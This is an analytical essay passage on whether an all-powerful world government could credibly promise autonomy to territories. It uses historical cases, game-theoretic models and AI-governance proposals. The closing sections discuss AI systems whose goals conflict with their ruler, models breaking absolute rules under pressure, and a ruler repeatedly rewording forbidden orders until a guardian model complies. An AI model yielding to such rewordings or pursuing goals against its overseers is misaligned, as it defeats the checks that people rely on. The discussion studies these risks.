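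Germann and Sambanis found that lost autonomy is associated with new nonviolent separatist claims and, when the loss is recent, with the turn from nonviolence to violence. Political exclusion was also linked to the turn to violence, but less strongly to the first appearance of separatist claims. This makes it harder to equate lost autonomy with political exclusion.

The timing of an autonomy arrangement may also matter. Juon and Bochsler (2023), in *The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time*, note that earlier research found that autonomy reduced conflict on average but was associated with conflict during some prominent regime changes. The rise of a world government would be the largest regime change in history, so results from countries with stable regimes may be a poor guide to its early years.

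André Lecours argues in *Secessionism and Autonomy* that autonomy reduces support for secession if it keeps adapting to what the minority wants, and increases that support if it does not change. South Tyrol's recent reform fits the first part of his argument. Åland does not yet fit the second, because its reform has stalled but, according to Jansson, few people there wish to replace the system.

A government that knew this research might keep its promises out of prudence, but only if a revolt could hurt it. Siroky and Cuffe's data end in 2000, so they don't cover Hong Kong, where the enormous protests of 2019 stopped almost completely after China imposed its security law. In their analysis, groups with support from abroad were much more likely to be separatist, and a singleton's subjects could get no such support.

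Siroky and Cuffe mention that states revoke autonomy to get hold of resources, as in Sudan, or because they fear that a border people will side with a foreign enemy. A singleton would have no foreign enemies, so the second reason would not apply, but it could still revoke autonomy to get resources such as oil.

### Peoples who never agreed to the state

Åland's leaders at least decided in 1922 to make the autonomy work. Many indigenous peoples never agreed to be part of the state around them, and some never learned that it had claimed them. Locke thought dissenters could leave and found a new commonwealth in the "empty places" of the world. Many of the places that European settlers called empty were inhabited, and the inhabitants often lost their own governments when settlers left home to live there.

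The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, by 144 votes to 4. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand voted against it, though all four later endorsed it. Article 3 gives indigenous peoples the right to self-determination, which means freely deciding their political status. Article 4 covers autonomy in "internal and local affairs" and the means to pay for it. Article 46 rules out reading the Declaration as support for anything that would break up an independent state or impair its political unity. African governments worried about secession had insisted on stronger wording in that article before they would vote for the Declaration.

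Together, these articles offer self-government within a state, whether or not the people concerned accepted that state. This may be the most that governments would have voted for, but it does not address the claim of a people who say that nobody had the right to annex them. The Declaration is also not a treaty, so it has no court of its own. Under a world government, article 46 would protect the unity of the only existing state.

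Tribes in the United States have had something closer to an agreement, because the federal government signed hundreds of treaties with them. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a weak nation does not give up its right to govern itself when it accepts the protection of a strong one. A protected zone under a singleton would need nearly the same legal theory.

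The Cherokee lost their land despite winning the case, because Marshall's ruling protected them from Georgia only as long as the federal government was willing to restrain the state. The federal government made a treaty with a small faction that had no authority to sign for the nation, and in 1838 the army began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee west. Perhaps 4,000 of them died.

Another treaty, of 1867, gave the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache a veto over further cessions of their reservation, which needed the signatures of three quarters of the adult men. In 1900 Congress opened the land to settlers under an agreement that too few had signed. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe and that judges would not examine its motives. The veto was as clear on paper as Åland's, but no court would enforce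 it against Congress.

American courts have sometimes been more helpful. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in eastern Oklahoma still existed, because Congress had never clearly abolished it. The state therefore could not prosecute a Native American for a serious crime committed there. Two years later, after a justice from the *McGirt* majority had died, the court let the state prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on such land in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta*, again by five votes to four. In 2025 Oklahoma's supreme court held that a Muscogee citizen who lived and worked on the reservation still had to pay state income tax.

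*McGirt* also confirmed that Congress could abolish the reservation if it said so plainly. Tribal governments run police forces, courts and hospitals, and Congress has mostly supported their self-government since the 1970s. But their legal position depends on the restraint of Congress, which took most of their land, and on the votes of one or two judges.

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have no treaty or vote and probably don't know that they live in India. They may number only 50 to 200. They shoot arrows at visitors, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary who landed there. India forbids anyone to approach the island, largely because common diseases could wipe the islanders out. In March 2025 the police arrested another American, who had gone ashore for a few minutes.

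A community this isolated cannot meet the conditions for a usable right to leave, because teaching its children about other ways of life would risk killing them. A common government that insisted on an adviser for every eighteen-year-old would do far more harm there than one that stayed away. The islanders have made it reasonably clear that they want to be left alone, and a rule barring outsiders protects that choice better than any right they could claim in court.

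The Tagaeri and Taromenane are isolated peoples who live near oil fields in Ecuador's Amazon forest, on land that companies want. In a judgment published in March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Ecuador responsible for failing to protect them, in a case others brought on their behalf. An outside court can therefore help people who do not know it exists, though the court still relies on Ecuador to carry out the judgment.

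### Which protections needed an outsider

A guarantor was not always enough to protect a territory's autonomy. The UN let Ethiopia absorb Eritrea, and Britain could not hold China to its treaty on Hong Kong. Some territories have also kept their autonomy without one. Guna Yala has done so for a century without a formal guarantor, and Åland has done so for the eighty years since its guarantor, the League of Nations, dissolved.

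Outsiders nonetheless did several things that nobody could do under a singleton. Austria took South Tyrol's case to an assembly that Italy did not control. Britain admitted people from Hong Kong after failing to protect their institutions. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to end its campaign against Kosovo's Albanians, and a NATO-led force is still in Kosovo. Nobody had promised Kosovo this help in 1989, and thousands of people died before it came.

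Ten states signed the *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1921), which banned fortifications on Åland. If the League's Council had to decide whether one of them had broken the treaty, the accused state's vote did not count towards the required unanimity, so that a guilty state could not block action against itself. A world charter could copy this rule for its own council, but the accused would also command the only army.

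A local veto, a court, a rule about who may settle in a territory, and the solidarity that has helped the Guna can all exist under a single government. These protections worked in Åland and failed in Kosovo, Kashmir and the Kiowa reservation because of how governments treated the veto, not how it was worded. Finland's leaders accepted that a "no" from Åland's parliament would bind them, while the governments in the other three cases found ways to obtain a "yes" or do without one.

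Finland's good behaviour towards Åland also depends partly on its relations with other countries. Sweden has reminded it of its international obligations from time to time, and a small country that wants its neighbours to honour treaties has a reason to honour its own. A singleton would have no neighbours whose trust it needed, so it would have much less to lose by breaking its word to a territory the size of Åland.

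## Why a promise of autonomy from an overwhelming power is hard to believe

In 1604 and 1605 James I of England borrowed £111,891 from his subjects, nominally for one year. In December 1609 he still owed them £20,363. No court could make the king pay, so his lenders depended on his goodwill. The people of a protected zone would likewise depend on the goodwill of a far stronger ruler.

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the promiser would lose by breaking it or cannot break it. Sincerity is not enough to make a promise credible. James may have fully intended to repay on time, but his intentions changed when he ran short of money.

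### England after 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how English kings lost and regained the ability to borrow. In 1617 the Crown spent £486,000 against revenue of £450,000. It sold its lands to cover such gaps, which reduced its later income, and forced wealthy subjects to lend on terms it did not keep.

A ruler can become trustworthy by setting a long precedent of good behaviour, or by accepting constraints that prevent it from breaking promises. North and Weingast say they have "very seldom observed" the first, mainly because rulers who need money eventually take it. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could not change its agreements without the consent of Parliament, which represented the owners of wealth. Because the Crown had given up the power to cheat its lenders, it could borrow far more than it had ever taken by force, and government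 borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years.

Historians disagree about how much the revolution changed. Murrell (2009) calls the English Bill of Rights insignificant in the subtitle of *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, and contrasts North and Weingast's account with Friedrich Hayek's view that the changes only summed up earlier developments. From 1689, war with France also gave the government a new reason to borrow. The war explains only why the government wanted the money, and lenders must also have expected repayment.

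The new constraints did not protect Irish Catholics. In 1691 the last Irish army fighting for the deposed James II surrendered at Limerick under a treaty that promised Irish Catholics the religious freedoms they had enjoyed under Charles II. About 14,000 of the soldiers then sailed to France, as the treaty allowed. From 1695 Ireland's Protestant parliament passed laws that barred Catholics from keeping arms or running schools. London's lenders could refuse the government its next loan, but Irish Catholics had no army left and nothing the government needed.

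### When breaking the promise pays

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a ruler gains *b* every year by leaving a zone alone, perhaps through trade or taxes that would stop if it broke its promise. By breaking the promise it gains *g* once, for instance by seizing the zone's land, and loses *b* from then on. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a benefit next year is worth to the ruler compared with the same benefit now. The value of keeping the promise for ever is then

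*b* + δ*b* + δ²*b* + … = *b*/(1 − δ).

The ruler keeps the promise only if *b*/(1 − δ) is at least *g*. If seizing the land is worth 80, the results are:

| Yearly gain *b* | Discount factor δ | Value of keeping the promise | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 100 | Keeps it |
| 5 | 0.90 | 50 | Breaks it |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | Breaks it |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2 | Breaks it |
| 0 | Any | 0 | Breaks it |

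The first two rows differ only in the ruler's patience. North and Weingast point out that a king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about future loans, and that rulers have often repudiated their debts during major wars.

The lower rows show what happens as the ruler's need for the zone shrinks. Medieval kings usually had good reason to repay their lenders, but some stopped repaying them when they found other sources of money. North and Weingast recount that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and that Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances.

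A singleton might be much more patient than these kings, since it would have no foreign wars to lose. But patience can make up for a small *b* only to a limited extent, and not at all if *b* is zero. With *b* at 0.1 and *g* at 80, the ruler keeps its promise only if δ is at least 0.99875, which means valuing a benefit a century away at at least 88 per cent of the same benefit today.

A zone with nothing the ruler needs might also have nothing worth taking, in which case *g* is zero too and the ruler has no selfish reason to break its promise. This may be the best hope for a small, poor zone, but the ruler has to keep the promise even in the year when *g* is highest. Suppose δ is 0.99 and *b* is 0.1, which makes keeping the promise worth 10 to the ruler. In most years the land is worth 2 to the ruler, but each year there is a 2 per cent chance that someone discovers a use for it worth 100.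 The zone then has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century.

Zones could improve their chances of keeping their autonomy by acting together. If a singleton gained 0.1 units of benefit a year from each of 1,000 zones, and all of them stopped cooperating when it betrayed one, it would lose 100 units a year. But this works only if the zones respond together and the singleton needs what they provide.

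### Promises made before the balance of power shifts

A ruler can also stop needing a group because the ruler grows stronger. In the 1990s the political scientist James Fearon used this to explain why some ethnic minorities fight when a new state forms around them. When Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991, its Serb minority faced a government that did not yet have a strong army. The government could offer the Serbs good terms, but they had to consider what it would do once it had built up its forces.

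Suppose the minority can expect 40 per cent of what is in dispute if it fights now, but only 10 per cent if it fights in ten years. The majority offers it 50 per cent for ever. Both sides would do better with that bargain than with a war. But in ten years the majority could cut the minority's share to just over 10 per cent without provoking a rebellion. If the minority foresees this and cares enough about the future, it fights now, even if the offer is sincere.

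Fear of future betrayal was one cause of the Croatian war, but Serbia's government also armed the Serb rebels, and its media spread terror of Croatian rule. Although the rebels fought early, they still lost. In 1995 Croatia's army, by then much stronger, retook most of the territory they held, and well over 100,000 Serbs fled.

The same problem could arise while a singleton was forming. A country on course for an unbeatable lead in AI might make generous promises while it was still vulnerable to sabotage or attack. If another country expected it to gain that lead, and nothing would hold it to its promises once it was safe, the other country would have a reason to attack early. The leader therefore has an interest in making its promises credible, even if it does not care about the zones.

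### Constitutions that people enforce themselves

North and Weingast say a constitution must be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have an incentive to keep the bargain after making it. In later work Weingast explained how citizens can provide that incentive. Suppose a ruler governs two groups, northerners and southerners, and will fall if both resist. The ruler takes 10 from the southerners and gives 4 of it to the northerners. If the southerners resist alone, they fail and are punished, so they will stay quiet unless they expect help, and the ruler has paid the northerners not to help.

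The northerners may help anyway if they think they will be next, but the two groups must also agree on what counts as an abuse. A constitution can draw a line that everyone recognises. When the ruler crosses it, each group knows it is time to act and expects the other to know it too. Weingast's main example was again 1688. The Tories had supported the Crown while it persecuted their rivals, the Whigs, but James II then turned on the Tories as well. The two parties joined against him and wrote down what future kings could not do.

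A world charter could draw such lines, and zones could promise to defend one another, but their resistance would deter the ruler only if the ruler still needed people. James II lost partly because officers such as John Churchill deserted to William of Orange, who had landed with a Dutch army. Even this famous case of citizens restraining their ruler therefore depended on a foreign invasion.

No outside power would exist to invade a singleton, and one with automated weapons would have no officers who could change sides. If machines also did nearly all the work, a general strike would do it little harm. Surveillance could expose a conspiracy before it spread. People might all agree that the ruler had broken the charter and still do nothing, because each knew that resistance would fail.

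### Small risks over a long time

A promise of autonomy may have to last for many generations, so even a small yearly risk matters. If there is a 1 per cent risk each year that the government will revoke a zone's autonomy, the chance of that autonomy lasting a century is only about 37 per cent, as with Somin's imagined world democracy. The chance falls below half after 69 years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 per cent. Even then, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 37 per cent.

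These figures assume a constant risk, but the risk might fall as people get used to the arrangement. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the zone has about an 82 per cent chance of keeping its autonomy indefinitely. The risk might also jump when a new government takes office or the ruler no longer needs the zone's workers. The calculation also treats every revocation as final, although in a world of many states, territories have sometimes regained their autonomy or become independent, often with foreign help.

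### What secession clauses have been worth

Some constitutions and treaties go beyond autonomy and give their members a right to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that founders may need such a clause to persuade wary members to join a new union. Countries negotiating a world federation might well insist on one.

The Soviet constitutions of 1936 and 1977 gave every union republic the right to secede freely. For decades republics could not use this right in practice, because anyone who campaigned for secession risked prison. On 11 March 1990 Lithuania declared independence, and three weeks later the Soviet legislature finally passed a law on how to secede. A republic needed the votes of two thirds of all its eligible voters, so if turnout was 80 per cent, 83 per cent of those voting had to vote yes. It then had to wait up to five years, during which a tenth of the voters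 could demand a second referendum with the same threshold. Parts of the republic could vote separately to stay in the Soviet Union.

Lithuania ignored the procedure. Moscow cut off its oil, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius. The Soviet government recognised Lithuania's independence that September, after a failed coup had left it too weak to refuse. The Soviet case shows how a government can keep a right on paper while regulating it so heavily that nobody can use it.

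Article 39 of Ethiopia's 1995 constitution gives every "nation, nationality and people" an unconditional right to secede, which the government may not suspend even in an emergency. To secede, a people needs a two-thirds vote in its own legislature and a majority in a referendum, which the federal government must organise within three years. No people seceded under the clause in its first thirty years.

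The Sidama people's attempt to form a separate region within Ethiopia, a milder right than secession, shows what can go wrong. They requested a referendum in July 2018, and the constitution required a vote within a year. The government missed the deadline, dozens of people died in the unrest that followed, and the vote took place in November 2019. A year later Ethiopia's government and the region of Tigray went to war after a dispute over whether Tigray could hold its own election. Tigray was not trying to secede, but the war, which may have killed hundreds of thousands of people, gives reason to doubt that a region could rely on a peaceful referendum.

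Since 2003, Liechtenstein's constitution has allowed each of the country's 11 communes to secede. A majority of a commune's voters can start the process, but a law or treaty must then settle the terms. No commune has tried. The promise of a right to secede is easy to believe partly because the country has about 40,000 people and no army.

The European Union's exit clause has the best record. Under article 50 of its main treaty, a member that gives notice leaves after two years, even without a deal, unless it and all the other members agree to extend the period. The automatic deadline stops the union from keeping a member in by stalling. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020. But the UK also had its own army, police, courts and tax offices throughout, and the EU had no troops to send. A singleton could adopt the text of article 50, but that would not recreate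 the balance of power that made it work.

Canada is a more encouraging case of a government much stronger than any of its provinces. In 1995 Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty. Three years later, in the *Quebec Secession Reference*, the Supreme Court ruled that Quebec could not leave unilaterally, but that a clear majority on a clear question would create a duty to negotiate. The court left politicians to decide what counted as clear and declined to supervise the talks, though it warned that a side that negotiated unreasonably might lose support abroad. A world court could not give that warning, because there would be no foreign states. In 2000 Canada's parliament passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge both the question and the majority, so one party to the dispute decides whether the duty to negotiate has arisen.

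Alberta has since tested the earlier stages of the process. In December 2025 a judge there found that a proposed independence question conflicted with the constitution, including the treaty rights of indigenous peoples. The provincial government was already changing its law so that citizens' proposals would no longer have to pass that test. In a non-binding vote on 19 October 2026, Albertans could choose to remain in Canada or to begin the legal process towards a binding referendum on separation (Cournoyer, 2026, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*). About 76 per cent chose to remain.

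The Canadian government campaigned against separation but, unlike Spain in Catalonia, did not send police to stop the vote. This is good evidence that a strong government can tolerate a campaign to leave it, but weaker evidence of what Canada would do after losing. Keith Wilson, a separatist leader, still saw some value in the defeat, telling the Associated Press that at least a quarter of Albertans felt the province should be treated better (ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026)). Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, promised not to call another referendum on separation "for as long as I am premier" (BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026)), but her successor could still call one.

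### Honduras's charter zones

Honduras tried to make a promise of autonomy last for decades by putting it into several legal forms. In 2013 it amended its constitution and passed a law to create zones called ZEDEs, with their own administration and regulations. National law still governed matters such as defence, foreign relations and elections. If a later government repealed the law, existing investors were to keep its protection for at least ten years.

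An American company founded one of these zones, Próspera, on the island of Roatán. Its charter provided for low taxes, a private arbitration centre and its own police. In March 2021 the company and the official who headed the zone signed an agreement to keep the rules stable until 2064 or ten years after any repeal, whichever came first. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), a ruling by arbitrators at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, gives the background to the dispute.

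The promise was in trouble within 13 months. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning against the zones, and in April 2022 Congress repealed the law. Congress also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but that needed a second two-thirds vote, which never came, so the zones kept their constitutional protection against Congress. In September 2024, however, the Supreme Court ruled that the whole framework, which it had upheld in 2014, had been unconstitutional from the beginning. The company accuses Castro's government of packing the court. Honduras denies that the 2021 agreement binds it.

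The company had already taken Honduras to arbitration in December 2022, so the case continued after the country left the arbitration centre in August 2024. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) asks the arbitrators either to restore the company's rights or to award it $1.63 billion. Some reports instead put the claim at nearly $11 billion, which is close to the company's experts' estimate of what the whole business plan would have been worth. The company also argues that Honduras owed it 50 years of stability, because Honduras had promised that to investors from Kuwait and had agreed to treat American investors no worse.

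In March 2026 the arbitrators refused to hear Honduras's latest objections separately, so the case is moving to the merits (ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026)). That month a new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the treaty to rejoin the arbitration centre. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that his government wanted to attract investment, but indigenous and human rights groups objected that the system puts foreign capital above their rights. Próspera was still operating in June 2026 (El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026)), though the zones remained legally void in September (Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026)).

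Honduras returned to arbitration because it needed foreign investors, which in the model means that *b* was still well above zero. If it loses and refuses to pay, the company can ask courts in other countries to seize Honduran assets there. A singleton would have no assets abroad, and there would be no foreign courts. Even in Honduras, only the investors have this protection, and a resident who moved to Próspera for its laws has no similar claim under the trade agreement if those laws disappear.

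The Honduran case also shows why people may not want every promise to be unbreakable. One government tried to bind its successors for more than forty years, a period covering about ten presidential elections, but voters later chose a candidate who opposed the zones. An unbreakable promise would have protected the investors' plans, but it would also have kept Hondurans from correcting what many of them considered a mistake.

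### Rulers who keep their word anyway

The model leaves out conscience and habit. Some rulers keep promises because they think it wrong to break them, or because breaking them never occurs to them. Finland's treatment of Åland probably owes something to both. Officials who have worked under a rule for their whole careers often come to see it as something that can't be changed, and a singleton's officials could do the same.

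The historical evidence against relying on a ruler's good intentions is weaker for a singleton than it looks. North and Weingast attribute broken promises largely to rulers' need for money, especially in wartime. A rich singleton without enemies would have less need to cheat anyone, so its good intentions might be tested less often than those of James I.

A ruler may keep a promise of autonomy out of conviction, but that conviction ends with the ruler unless successors share it. People who want power for its own sake also try harder to get it, and a single success could end the promise. The habit of keeping the promise can outlast individual rulers, but it is weakest when the promise is new, and it may give way if breaking the promise suddenly becomes very profitable.

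People in a zone would also struggle to tell a sincere ruler from one that was waiting to break its promise. Suppose they initially think the two are equally likely, and that an insincere ruler has a 5 per cent chance of breaking its promise in any year. After 20 years without a breach, they can be about 74 per cent confident that their ruler is sincere. But if an insincere ruler would keep every promise until it no longer needed the zone, those 20 years are no evidence of sincerity. A machine's convictions might never change, but its subjects would still need technical safeguards to check what those convictions were.

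## Ways to make the promise hold

A ruler with overwhelming power can refuse any limit on that power. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse therefore argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. Until then, the leading power needs partners, fears its rivals and cannot be sure of winning. It might agree to share control of its forces, to leave others able to defend themselves, to set an end date for its own authority, or to build machines that refuse to break the charter.

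### Divided control

Under divided control, the common government can use force only if several independent parties agree. The arrangement is much stronger if their agreement is physically necessary as well as legally required. For example, if the government's armed drones cannot fly without a code, and four councils each hold part of it, a president who ignores the law still cannot send the drones into a protected zone.

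MacAskill and Hadshar's formula shows why this is attractive. If four leaders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of authoritarian impulses, the chance that all four have them is only 0.16 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide authoritarian wave, and that each leader's chance of such impulses is 80 per cent during a wave and about 13 per cent otherwise. Each leader's overall risk is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all four have these impulses is now about 4.1 per cent, roughly 26 times what the formula gives. With ten leaders, the formula gives one in ten million, but the chance in this example is about one in 93.

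The holders' diversity therefore matters more than their number. MacAskill and Hadshar would admit only democracies, partly because of a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AI project, the figure was 31 per cent. Choosing those countries may make each leader less likely to go wrong, but the countries are close allies with similar politics, so they are also more likely to go wrong together.

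Even four democratic governments might all betray a zone because they want its oil or dislike its marriage customs. The zone itself should therefore be one of the holders, at least for decisions about the use of force on its own territory.

Divided control also makes it harder to use force for good purposes. Suppose each of four holders has a 20 per cent chance of supporting an abusive use of force and a 90 per cent chance of supporting a justified one, such as freeing people whom a community is holding captive. If they decide independently, the results are:

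| Who must agree | Chance that abusive force goes ahead | Chance that justified force goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One leader alone | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of four | 18% | 99.6% |
| Any three of four | 2.7% | 95% |
| All four | 0.16% | 66% |

Requiring unanimity would leave about a third of the captives without help. Requiring only two votes would be hardly safer than trusting one leader.

The holders could undo the arrangement by colluding, and the government could undo it by secretly building drones that need no code. The holders would therefore need inspectors in the factories as well as a share of the code.

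### Defences and supplies that the centre does not control

A zone that can defend itself makes betrayal less profitable. If seizing the zone's land is worth 80 to the ruler but would destroy equipment worth 90 to it, the ruler has no selfish reason to break its promise, even if it needs nothing from the zone.

Ukraine's experience shows the danger of giving up such a capacity. In 1994 it agreed to surrender the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had left on its territory, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain gave it assurances about its borders. Nobody had undertaken to enforce those assurances, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine might never have been able to use the weapons, since Moscow controlled the launch codes, but they had given it bargaining power.

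Weapons that deter the centre can also threaten a zone's neighbours, and a charter that banned anything capable of killing outsiders on a massive scale would rule out the most effective ones. Purely defensive weapons would avoid this problem, but they may not be strong enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. The centre could also outgrow a zone's defences, so that an invasion that would cost it 90 this decade might cost it 9 in the next. And if a zone could hold out against the centre, the order would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

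A zone could instead control something that the centre needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and a founding charter could do the same across zones. The centre could end its dependence by building its own factories, but that would probably take long enough for the zones to notice. However, a zone with a monopoly on a vital component could extort everyone else by threatening to withhold it.

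Fear of revolt can also lead rulers to give up power in a way that is hard to reverse. Goldstein and Salib discuss a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that might rebel. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know the elite could stop once the danger passed. Giving them the vote is more convincing, because a vote is harder to take back than a payment. A world government that feared resistance in its early years could likewise give zones seats and vetoes instead of assurances.

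Goldstein and Salib admit that the risk of revolution might eventually fall to zero, but they doubt it for two reasons. Powerful weapons may become cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten the state, and a ruler's AI systems may have goals of their own that conflict with the ruler's. Neither would be a reassuring protection. Cheap, powerful weapons are the danger that makes policing necessary in Bostrom's vulnerable world, and AI systems that disobey their ruler might not respect the zones either.

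### Charters that expire

MacAskill and Hadshar want the first AI project to operate under explicitly interim terms, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years. They think designing a good world government is very hard now, and that people will do it better later with the help of advanced AI.

Their precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in 1964 under interim agreements. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and started with about 61 per cent of the votes. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent, and Comsat gradually lost its role as manager. So the strongest member gave up control. But the Americans needed foreign partners to run a global network, because a satellite link needs a ground station at each end. A singleton would not need partners, so it could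 let the talks fail and carry on alone.

Much depends on what happens if nobody agrees on new terms. If the old terms continue, the government has little reason to negotiate. If its powers lapse, the zones have more leverage, but nobody would have authority to stop a plague or a war. The charter could preserve the government's power to prevent mass killing and let its other powers lapse, including those to tax zones or regulate their schools. The government might still ignore the deadline, or use each term to secure a longer one, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity".

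Renegotiation is also dangerous for the zones. If the charter were renegotiated every ten years and a zone had a 10 per cent chance of losing its autonomy each time, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of keeping it for a century. A safer charter would let the centre's powers expire but keep the zones' guarantees in force until the zones agreed to change them.

MacAskill and Hadshar would also fix each country's share of votes in the project. Otherwise, once countries could create digital citizens or raise children with robots, whichever country increased its population fastest could take control. They acknowledge that fixed shares might eventually become very disproportionate, which is another reason to renegotiate.

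### Assurances to countries outside the project

Countries outside the first AI project might fear that it would soon rule them. MacAskill and Hadshar think this fear could lead them to steal the AI system, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. They therefore want the project to give outsiders major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, though they are reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project.

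The most convincing assurances would be those the project delivered before it became invulnerable. A promise to share medicines in ten years is worth less than factories that can make them now. A copy of the AI system would be worth even more, but only if the recipient could run it without the project's chips and updates. Each transfer makes outsiders safer from the project but also gives more people access to dangerous technology. And if the project later gains an overwhelming lead, the factories may no longer protect anyone.

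An assurance of sovereignty protects governments, but not necessarily the people they rule. If the project promised never to interfere in a dictatorship, it could not help anyone whom the dictator refused to let out. It could instead give the assurance only to governments that let people leave, and promise to admit those who left. Dictators would find that offer less reassuring, and some might prefer to attack.

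### AI systems that uphold a charter

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the technical case for near-permanent institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed statement of goals without change.
2. AGI systems could interpret that statement in new situations and carry it out.
3. If the systems' own goals began to drift, others could restore them from the original copies.
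4. An institution that ran on such systems and had no military or economic rival could therefore pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

Machines could be given a tyrant's goals, but they could also be built to uphold a charter that protects zones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that two countries could verifiably build their automated armies to obey a treaty between them, and that a third party could build "treaty bots" to enforce it. Under a singleton, the soldiers and police would be machines built to enter a zone only on the charter's terms. The ruler could not break its promise just by giving an order, because it would first have to replace the machines.

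Goldstein and Salib doubt that people would want such strong and lasting bargains when contracts, elections and legislation already offer commitments of many strengths and lengths. Their doubt is reasonable in ordinary politics, but those commitments work because somebody can enforce them, and nobody can enforce a singleton's commitments to a zone.

Legal scholars have studied a more modest version. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) proposed designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such agents would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before governments entrust agents with power, someone should verify that the agents obey the law even when told not to.

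The case for law-following AI is strongest for agents that work for governments. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that courts are a weak check on officials, who may have legal immunity or expect a pardon. Human officials may still refuse an unlawful order because they fear prison or disgrace, or because of their conscience. An AI agent built only to do what its superior intends would by default lack these reasons to refuse. James II fell partly because his officers could change sides. Law-following agents would restore some of that capacity to refuse.

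But a machine that follows the law also follows changes in the law. O'Keefe and colleagues see an advantage in law's established ways of settling disputes about its meaning, but under a singleton, the central government might control all of them. India's Supreme Court upheld the end of Kashmir's autonomy, so law-following police would have enforced it.

The alternative is for machines to interpret the charter themselves, which raises the workshop participants' question of whether they should follow its text or its purpose. India's constitution allowed Kashmir's special status to end only on the recommendation of an assembly that had dissolved in 1957. A machine that followed the text strictly might have treated that status as permanent, while one that followed the purpose might have accepted another body's recommendation. Whoever chose the method of interpretation would have decided the case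 decades in advance.

### How well AI systems keep to written principles

AI companies already publish documents that say how their models should behave, and researchers have tested whether the models comply. In *SpecEval* (2025), an Anthropic model tested against Anthropic's own principles had the best result, an average of 84 per cent. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts drawn from the company's rules. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, but the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 per cent. The prompts were simple, everyday ones, and GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, graded all the answers, including its own.

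A charter's guardian would face harder tests from people trying to make it fail. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tested models on rules that the companies' documents treat as absolute, and some prompts pressured the model to break them. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's absolute rules in 36 per cent of tests, and the newer GPT-5.5 broke them in 32 per cent of a smaller set of the same tests. On Anthropic's rules, one Claude model had no violations in 88 tests and another had three in 87.

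The exact violation rates are uncertain. When Rhodes and Singer had other AI models judge a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 22.5 to 42.5 per cent, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. Their method also tends to overstate violations, because it drops some of the qualifications in the original rules. The tests still show that some models can keep absolute rules far more reliably than others.

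Even a perfect score in 88 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. A ruler could also keep rewording a forbidden order. If a guardian wrongly obeyed 1 per cent of such orders, and each rewording were an independent attempt, 300 rewordings would give the ruler a 95 per cent chance of success. Human soldiers differ, so an argument that persuades one may not persuade the next, but if a million machines run the same model, wording that works on one will probably work on all of them.

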